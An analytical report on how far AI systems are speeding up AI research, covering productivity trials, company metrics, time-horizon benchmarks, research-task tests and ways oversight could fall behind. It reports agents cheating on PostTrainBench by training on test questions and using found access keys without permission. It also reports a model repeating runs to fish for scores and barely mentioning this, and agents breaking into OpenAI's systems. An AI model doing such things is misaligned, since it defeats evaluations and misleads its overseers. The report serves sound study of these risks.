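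METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The original group now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new group took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were missing from the data. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably put off others. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. Timing also became unreliable because people worked on something else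 while an agent ran.

So the best method for checking people's impressions began to fail just as AI became more useful. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that participants do not choose, and more careful questionnaires. In early 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording (METR, 2026). METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. Few of the people METR contacted responded (about 2 percent of those it emailed), so the results may not represent technical workers in general.

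Speed and value differ because people change what they do when some tasks become cheap. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes documents and code changes in an eight-hour day. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five. With AI, each takes one hour. Suppose that the engineer values a balance of the two and always splits the day evenly, so that output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each. There are then three ways to calculate the gain:

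| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster would the old day's work go with AI? | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.67 times |
| How much more valuable is the new day's work? | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 times |
| How long would the new day's work have taken without AI? | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3 times |

The answer to the last question is the largest because it includes work that nobody would have done without AI. One of Anthropic's examples has this problem. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But the company had long put off such work, so it did not gain four years of research it would otherwise have done. Anthropic's poll tried to exclude extra tasks of this kind, but METR suspects that respondents to such polls still base their answers on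 the work they do now. In a review of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, METR concluded that an earlier and smaller staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

### Judgement about what to try next

Lines of code and hours saved are poor measures of whether AI can choose good experiments, so Anthropic tested that separately. It looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when a researcher had started on a detour. It showed several Claude models only the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51 percent of the time, and by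 April 2026 Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

The comparison does not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. The company chose moments at which people had gone wrong, and it warns that the comparison is not like for like. When it ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20 percent. If these two sets covered every decision, Mythos Preview would beat the researchers overall only if they went wrong more than two-thirds of the time. If they went wrong a quarter of the time, it would win about 31 percent of comparisons.

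The 127 extra moments tested whether the judge simply favours suggestions from models like itself. The low score shows that it does not always do so, though a milder bias could remain. The judge also had information showing that one path had failed, while nobody had tried the other, which makes the untried path look better. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either number, because the same judge scored the models on the same moments. However, with 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points.

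### Agent hours and OpenAI's "research intern"

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mostly measure how heavily the company uses coding agents, which are AI systems that work through many steps without a person approving each one. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the ratio had been below one. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI output a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

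An hour of an agent's running time can be worth less than an hour of a researcher's work, or much more. Some of the time may go to failed attempts, or to several agents working on the same problem so that a person can keep the best answer. On the other hand, Anthropic describes a case in which Claude took two hours to trace a crash that would normally have taken two to three days. A ratio of 3.1 therefore does not mean that OpenAI has gained the equivalent of three extra researchers for each one it employs. Spending has the same weakness, because it measures what goes into research rather than what it produces.

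Experiment counts are a closer measure of research output. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per person running them rose through 2026 and in August reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew considerably over that period, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

The timing of the record is another reason for caution. After agents broke into its research systems in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. New security rules in August then cut the computing power for its most advanced class of model, Astra, by another 59 percent in a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, so experiments per person could reach a record in a month when the rules were limiting work on the company's most capable model.

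OpenAI's most useful figure may be how often people helped its agents. Between January and July, the agents succeeded more often at tasks of various lengths. But in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out the uncertain ones. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced.

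OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, first set the goal in an October 2025 livestream, he spoke of "an intern-level AI research assistant", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI now applies the term to any system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It cites "our measurements" as the basis for its claim but doesn't name the test or the success rate it used. The published figure on human help covers only tasks of up to eight hours.

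Frequent intervention is consistent with the claim, since the definition allows for human direction and real interns need supervision too. But the definition is so loose that OpenAI was almost certain to meet it in some form. Its next goal, for March 2028, is more demanding and calls for a system that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input (Fortune, 2026). An intern that needs well-defined tasks belongs to the directed stage, in which people still choose the problems.

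### From eight times the code to faster AI progress

Kwa tried to calculate how much more research Anthropic's staff get done if they really produce eight times as much code. The simplest version of the model is

U = M^β

Here M is the growth in code, β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI, and U is the growth in a researcher's total output. Kwa sets β to one half, so U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Total output grows less than eightfold because researchers also have to think, read results and talk to colleagues, and in the model AI speeds up none of these.

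U stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Sensible researchers would not have produced eight times as much code if the extra were almost worthless, because they would have spent their time on something else, and they would have produced even more if it were worth a great deal. The weak point is the assumption that researchers choose sensibly, since Kwa notes that people may write extra code because working with agents is fun.

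Wordier code also accounts for part of the growth. In METR's first trial, programmers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold growth to 4.4-fold. Wordiness probably does not explain much more than that, because output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, and has more than tripled since. Kwa's central estimate for U is about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the analysis.

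More productive researchers still share the same hardware. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, assumes that the pace of algorithmic research grows with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. Greenblatt also assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of AI progress and bigger training runs for the rest. Combining these assumptions with Kwa's formula, and holding compute fixed, gives the following multiples of the pace without AI:

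| Quantity | Counting every line | Allowing for wordier code |
|---|---|---|
| Code per engineer | 8 | 4.4 |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Pace of algorithmic research | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Pace of AI progress | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The last line is uncertain. Greenblatt considers any exponent for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the 1.5 anywhere from 1.2 to 1.7. In April 2026, Greenblatt also guessed that AI helped Anthropic as much as if its staff worked about 1.55 times as fast, far less than the fourfold gain in the poll. On the same assumptions, that would make AI progress about 1.2 times as fast.

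Anthropic's estimate is in this range. In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic put the effect on overall progress below a factor of two. It said a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the fourfold gain its staff had reported. Greenblatt disputes this and calculates that a roughly fivefold gain would be enough. The difference matters to anyone relying on such polls for a warning, because a company whose staff really were four times as productive would be close to doubling its pace on Greenblatt's numbers but far from it on Anthropic's.

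Anthropic also tried to measure progress directly, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast its best models improved before and after various dates. Improvement sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date chosen. The estimate for Mythos Preview was imprecise because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it.

Faster progress alone does not show that AI caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the progress and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. The company regards this as its most direct evidence, but can't publish the details. It also followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. The contributions were real, but they were smaller than people had first thought or of a different kind,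 and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June, it still judged the model to be well below its human engineers in AI research, and found that it was on the expected trend.

Anthropic also argues in its system card, less convincingly, that any acceleration up to Mythos Preview must have come from earlier models, so it would not show what Mythos Preview itself can do. Greenblatt replies that if weaker models had already sped up research, a stronger one should speed it up more.

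### Metrics that could tell the difference

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research and with what effects. The right-hand column of the table gives a judgement on whether each metric could show that AI progress has sped up, rather than just the research work.

| Proposed metric | What it records | Evidence of faster AI progress? |
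|---|---|---|
| Research evaluations | AI scores on tasks such as replicating a paper | Weak: ability in tests only |
| Team comparisons | Results of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Weak: speed on selected tasks |
| Oversight exercises | How often monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | None |
| Misalignment evaluations | Tendency to deceive, cheat or sabotage | None |
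| Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Strong, but not of the cause |
| Staff surveys | How much faster people think they work | Weak |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's role in choices such as launching a training run | None |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, review, planning and so on | Indirect: may reveal the bottleneck |
| Defect records | Errors in AI-made work and when people found them | Indirect: corrects for quality |
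| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | None |
| Headcount | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Needed to find the cause |
| Use of compute | Division between training, experiments and running AI | Needed to find the cause |
| Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Weak |
| Permission lists | What AI may do without human approval | None |

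Compute efficiency is the only one of these measures that tracks AI progress directly. If the compute needed for a given score falls threefold every year and then begins to fall ninefold, software progress has doubled in pace, regardless of any change in lines of code or agent hours. But the compute needed for a fixed ability can fall while the best achievable score stays the same. The measured gain from some improvements also grows with the amount of compute used. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times the compute.

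More staff or more compute can improve efficiency even without AI, so efficiency needs to be read alongside headcount and compute use. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year. With Greenblatt's exponents, that growth would raise research input by a factor of about 1.6 in a year with no help from AI, which is as large as AI's whole effect in most of the estimates above. A company could credibly attribute a speed-up to AI if efficiency improved faster than growth in its staff and hardware could explain. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published enough for outsiders to do that calculation.

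Companies also have reasons to misreport how much of their research is automated. They might understate it for fear of government intervention, as Chan and colleagues note, or overstate it to impress customers and investors. The business professor Ethan Mollick saw "some marketing" in Anthropic's report, along with sincere belief. Detailed figures on compute would also be useful to rivals and might push them to speed up. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments receive the data confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry, and that outside organisations collect it to a common standard.

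Most of the metrics describe automation that has already happened, and they may change little at the most important moment. By Amdahl's law, automating the last task left to people, such as setting the direction of research, could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the share of work that AI does. The small amount of planning that OpenAI's agents do is therefore worth watching more closely than the much larger amount of code they write.

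## Testing AI systems on research work

Company records mix a model's ability with everything else that changes at a company, such as its staff, its hardware and the work it needs done. A test holds these things steady and gives every model, and sometimes people, the same work. The answers can be hard to mark, because while anyone can time a program to see whether it runs faster, judging whether a research finding is valuable takes an expert, and experts disagree. AI systems look far more capable on tests that a computer can mark than on tests that need an expert.

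### How METR calculates a time horizon

The best-known results are METR's time horizons. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

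A horizon of 27 hours does not mean that a model works alone for 27 hours. It describes how hard a task is, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, or an estimate where it has no reliable times.
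2. The model attempts each task six times. A program marks the results, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance on a two-hour task and a 20 percent chance on a 32-hour one. The horizon at 80 percent reliability is then two hours, a quarter of h.

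A 50 percent chance can also be an average across easy and impossible tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people in the comparison also start without knowing the project, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Someone who already knows it would finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon covers less than a day of that person's work.

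Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month doubling time of earlier years. If the faster trend held, 27 hours would become 270, or almost seven working weeks, by November 2027. That forecast is meaningful only if METR can still measure such long tasks.

### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR's previous set of 228 tasks included only 31 that took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Once a model solves nearly all of the tasks, its estimated time horizon depends on a few failures. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours on those tasks were unreliable.

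Longer tasks help, but calibrating them takes a lot of specialists' time. If two people each attempt fifty new 32-hour tasks, that takes 3,200 hours. Some attempts will fail, and it is not obvious how to count them.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such choices matter by rerunning the calculation without treating the human times as exactly known. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The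 slope would change if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

The trend also relies on each doubling of task length being an equal step for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems and found that, between two minutes and half an hour, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly regularly with task length, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on recent progress.

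The larger problem is that the tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. METR has found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, so its November report included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*). The newest models had still improved at this task. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Apparently, a design can reach the borderline without being useful to METR. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

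Horizons on companies' own work are also far shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons he inferred from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80 percent reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because METR did not measure those horizons directly and some staff requests may be impossible. Even if the gap were a third as large, an eight-hour horizon would correspond to less than an hour of ordinary company work.

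### Tests with a number to improve

Anthropic runs a simpler test on each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while ensuring it still passes the same correctness checks. Claude can rewrite and time the code any number of times. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

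Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold gain as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends on how wasteful the starting code is. A 52-fold gain means that code ran at under 2 percent of the speed it could have reached. Code that a company's engineers have already tuned for large training runs will have much less waste to remove. The comparison between models is sounder, since they all started from the same code. Anthropic gives a person's result after at most one working day, so the comparison with people doesn't show how far someone could get in a week.

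*PostTrainBench*, a test by Rank and colleagues, covers a larger part of AI development. An agent must improve a "base" model, which has only learned to predict text, on a given benchmark. One task is to improve Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. The agent has ten hours on a single H100, a data-centre chip, to find or create training data, choose a method, run the training and decide what to change.

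In *PostTrainBench* (2026), models trained by the best AI agent scored 23.2 percent, while the developers' official instruction-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1 percent. The agents tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and stronger models have appeared since.

The test's human baseline of 51.1 percent is not directly comparable with the agents' scores. The developers were not limited to ten hours on one chip, as the agents were, but they had to make a model that was good at many things, while an agent could concentrate on one benchmark. That helps explain why GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 89 percent at using outside software tools, beating the official version of Google's Gemma-3-4B. A team of people working under the agents' limits would be a better baseline.

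Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A program that checks only the final score would count all of this as research progress, so someone needs to inspect how the agent got its score, even when the test is graded numerically.

Better supporting software has since raised scores on the same tasks. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several examples, including DataMaster, which keeps a branching record of the data recipes it has tried, and AutoTrainess, which makes the agent follow explicit stages for planning, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo itself generates large numbers of similar tasks that developers can use to train the skill into the model. When a computer can mark the work, developers can use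 one good test as a pattern for many more and train models on those.

### Shadow evaluations

Peer review is the usual way to judge open-ended research, but its decisions are inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice tested this by having two separate committees review the same papers. The results suggested that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the papers accepted in the first. A developer could also submit dozens of AI-written papers and announce only the one that was accepted.

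*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced an alternative called a shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked that paper's authors to grade its answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent could not look up the findings, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

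The study used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The research question in the first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. In the second, it was how to detect that a tabular model's input data no longer resembles its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use, rented chips for experiments and full web access.

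The authors rated the personas paper a 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other paper a 1 ("Strong Reject"). Before seeing any results, twelve of the study's coauthors had estimated the chance of a weak acceptance or better, with a median estimate of 30 percent.

The engineering went much better than those coauthors had predicted. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix only one software bug, although nine of the eleven coauthors who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve. People also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

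Poor research decisions hurt both agents' results. Both began with ideas close to those in the original papers, then abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent fundamentally changed its approach after the first ten hours, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The agent working on the tables paper tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they did not work and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

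In fifteen rounds of self-review, a separate copy of the model never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But it listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers. They may also have preferred their own approach. That could easily change the verdict on a borderline paper, but it is less likely to explain scores of 1 and 2. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first agent's software was probably not the main cause. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

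### Rediscovering a method, and doing Epoch's work

The shadow evaluations gave the agents no numerical target. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that provided a target but still required a new idea. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with those of a technique recently invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models had not seen the paper on that technique and had no internet access.

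Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved a small gain, apparently by copying older methods. On a generous reading, this was 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it fell to 15 percent after Epoch adjusted for slower training and excluded improvements that did not count. Both models repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but its final report barely mentioned them. Kirgis and colleagues had found no such misrepresentation in their agents' work.

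Epoch also tested Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper during training. They still fell short of the paper's result, so they also had trouble turning a known idea into a working method.

This comparison overstates human performance because researchers publish the methods that work, and nobody counts the teams that used as much computing time and found nothing. A fairer baseline would give several human teams the same assignment and hardware and report all their results. The shadow evaluations have a milder version of this problem, because Kirgis and colleagues chose high-quality papers.

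Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had one attempt, no human help and roughly the information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the standard for human employees, and a score of 100 percent meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent.

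*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives an example of an AI system running an experiment as instructed but drawing a worthless conclusion from it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of ability. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

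A score of 82 percent can overstate how much of the job AI can do, because the missing items may be the hardest and someone has to find the mistakes before fixing them. The average can also understate progress, since Epoch removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it. The AI gets a single attempt without feedback, which is harsher than the conditions most new employees face.

### What separates the good results from the bad

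How well AI systems do at research seems to depend more on how quickly and reliably they can find out whether they are doing well than on whether the task requires execution or new ideas. The results partly support the view that AI can execute research but can't come up with the ideas for it. Agents ran hundreds of experiments without much help, then chose the wrong ones or drew the wrong lesson. But the failure in the Epoch test with the known paper was one of execution, and the models that had to invent a technique still failed when given a numerical target.

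| Test | Strongest models tested | Feedback during the work | Did AI match people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training speed-up | Claude Mythos Preview | Exact, after each run | Yes, by a wide margin |
| PostTrainBench | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 Codex Max | A score, after costlier training runs | Only on some tasks |
| Inventing a technique | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | A score blurred by chance, after expensive runs | No |
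| Shadow evaluations | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | AI reviewers' opinions | No |
| Epoch's staff work | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | None from people | No, except one task at a contractor's level |

Timing a small program is easy and gives a clear answer, so a model can try many changes and keep the best. But each trial of a training technique is expensive, and chance can make a useless technique look good, so someone has to decide whether a result is real before spending more on it. In a shadow evaluation, the agent also has to decide what would count as an answer.

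This is only a pattern across five tests that differ in other ways, including the models tested. On METR's trend, a model released five months after another would have a time horizon about 2.6 times as long, so the failures of Opus 4.8 may not apply to Fable 5.2. The best check on this is Epoch's November test, in which newer models showed the same weaknesses, though they performed better.

### Is research taste one more skill to learn?

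Researchers call the missing ability "taste", which includes choosing problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising a dead end. Anthropic suggests that AI systems may fail at taste for a time and then learn it, as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles.

There is some evidence for this. METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations rose from clearly unacceptable to borderline in a year, and Claude has become better at proposing the next step in Anthropic's research sessions. In Epoch's test, Anthropic's leading model went from 65 to 82 percent between October and November, while OpenAI's stayed at 65 percent. Anthropic's gain is large if the two rounds are comparable, but the score is an average that includes coding and data analysis, so better taste may account for little of it.

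Jokes and riddles may also be a poor guide to research, because people have written down many examples of both, whereas researchers mostly publish what worked and write little about why they abandoned other approaches. Much recent AI progress has come from rewarding models for answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that the measured acceleration in AI abilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that it might not extend to other work.

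A reliable AI reviewer could remove this obstacle by giving every research plan a score to train on. Kirgis and colleagues consider this possible, since their AI reviewers spotted many of the right problems. But both papers deserved rejection, so the study cannot show whether the reviewers recognise good research or would reject most papers. Testing that would require having them review strong papers too. In November, Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a bad sign, because training on such a reviewer's scores would reward the habits that models already have.

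Companies could also train models on records of their own experiments. A model could predict which of two past experiments worked and receive a reward if it was right. This should work best for small experiments, of which there are thousands. The model would learn much less about choosing the design of the next frontier model, because a company makes that decision rarely and may not understand its results until months later.

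Choosing a question worth asking is a separate skill from predicting results. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents chose their own questions and wrote five papers. Two other AI models reviewed the papers and gave average marks of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but only 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the main answer was partly predictable from the design of the study. AI reviewers are weak judges, for the reasons above, but they found the papers mostly sound and not very interesting, which is similar to what human experts concluded in the other tests.

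Models may still acquire research taste, but this evidence suggests that their taste will improve more slowly than their coding unless someone finds an easy way to score it. It also suggests that outsiders will have trouble telling when models have it.

### Does progress need research taste?

Anthropic also replies that AI could advance quickly even without good research taste. Big ideas such as the transformer are years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People could set directions while AI does the rest. If directing takes 5 percent of a researcher's time and AI does the other 95 percent of the work, each researcher could in principle direct 20 times as much work.

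That calculation treats a researcher's time as the only thing in short supply. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments a month. If one in ten experiments chosen by people gives a useful result, but only one in forty chosen by an AI does, the AI produces 2.5 useful results instead of 10, however fast it writes the code. It would need four times as many chips to catch up. A person directing 20 times as many projects may also choose less carefully. Choosing experiments well matters less when each trial takes little computing power, which is why Claude could do so well in the speed-up test.

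The invented training technique also poses a problem for Anthropic's reply. It was an incremental improvement, the kind that is supposed to need little inspiration, yet the agents could not match it even with 3,000 hours of chip time each. But they were working alone, and the reply is strongest when people still set the direction.

According to a summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's AI progress had roughly doubled in pace, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that the estimate rules out the strongest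 claims about bottlenecks, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

AI progress can probably speed up a good deal while people judge which research is worth doing. The tests give much less support to the idea that progress would keep that pace if AI systems had to make those judgments themselves. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much is improving a known score. A company could find out by letting AI agents choose a random share of its experiments, then comparing the progress per hour of chip time with that from experiments its researchers chose.

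## Judging how faster AI research could lead to catastrophe

Faster AI research would lead to catastrophe only through further steps, any of which might not happen. If AI systems produced ten years of progress in one, but every new model behaved as its developers intended and only well-meaning people could use it, the main result would be better medicines and software, sooner.

The most prominent attempt to describe those steps is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, which came out of a University of Cambridge programme on AI policy. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026). They name three risks: AI's abilities may grow faster than society can steer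 them or adapt, people may lose oversight and control of AI systems, and a company or state may escape the usual checks on its power.

The paper shows that people at AI companies and outside academics can agree on how an intelligence explosion might go wrong. It is not independent confirmation that such an explosion is likely, since two of its authors, Davidson and Eth, also wrote Forethought's case for one.

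### The mid-2028 extrapolation

Chan and colleagues write that by mid-2028, AI may be able to do research projects that take people months. They base this on METR's time horizons, which they read as doubling about every three months since 2024. METR's November figures lead to a similar estimate. If horizons keep growing from 27 hours at the latest rate, they will reach about 1,000 hours, or six months of full-time work, by mid-2028. At the older doubling time of seven months, they would reach only about 180 hours, or one month.

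A six-month time horizon might shrink to about six weeks at 80 percent reliability. METR's tasks also have checkable answers, unlike much research. Chan and colleagues call the extrapolation tentative and mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

Some forecasters expect full automation sooner. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that AI will probably reach a stronger milestone during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The milestone is the point at which a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

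### How oversight could fall behind

Suppose a company's staff used to make about 1,000 changes to its research code a day, and can carefully check that many. Then AI agents start making 50,000 a day. If staff still check 1,000, chosen at random, they see 2 percent of the changes. If one change in 10,000 is dangerous, the agents make five dangerous changes a day, and staff catch about one every ten days.

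AI reviewers could check all 50,000, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to make AI oversight reliable and that recent models have become harder to oversee. People may also lose the expertise to judge the AI reviewers' reports once they stop doing the research themselves.

Careful testing also takes calendar time. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, as Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) note in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. If progress were ten times faster, six months would bring as much progress as five years does now. The company would have to shorten its tests or hold back newer models while it finished testing an old one.

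No technical barrier stops a company from holding its AI systems back when it can no longer check their work. This path to disaster therefore depends on the company choosing to carry on. Competition makes that plausible. Field and colleagues interviewed a professor who predicted that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

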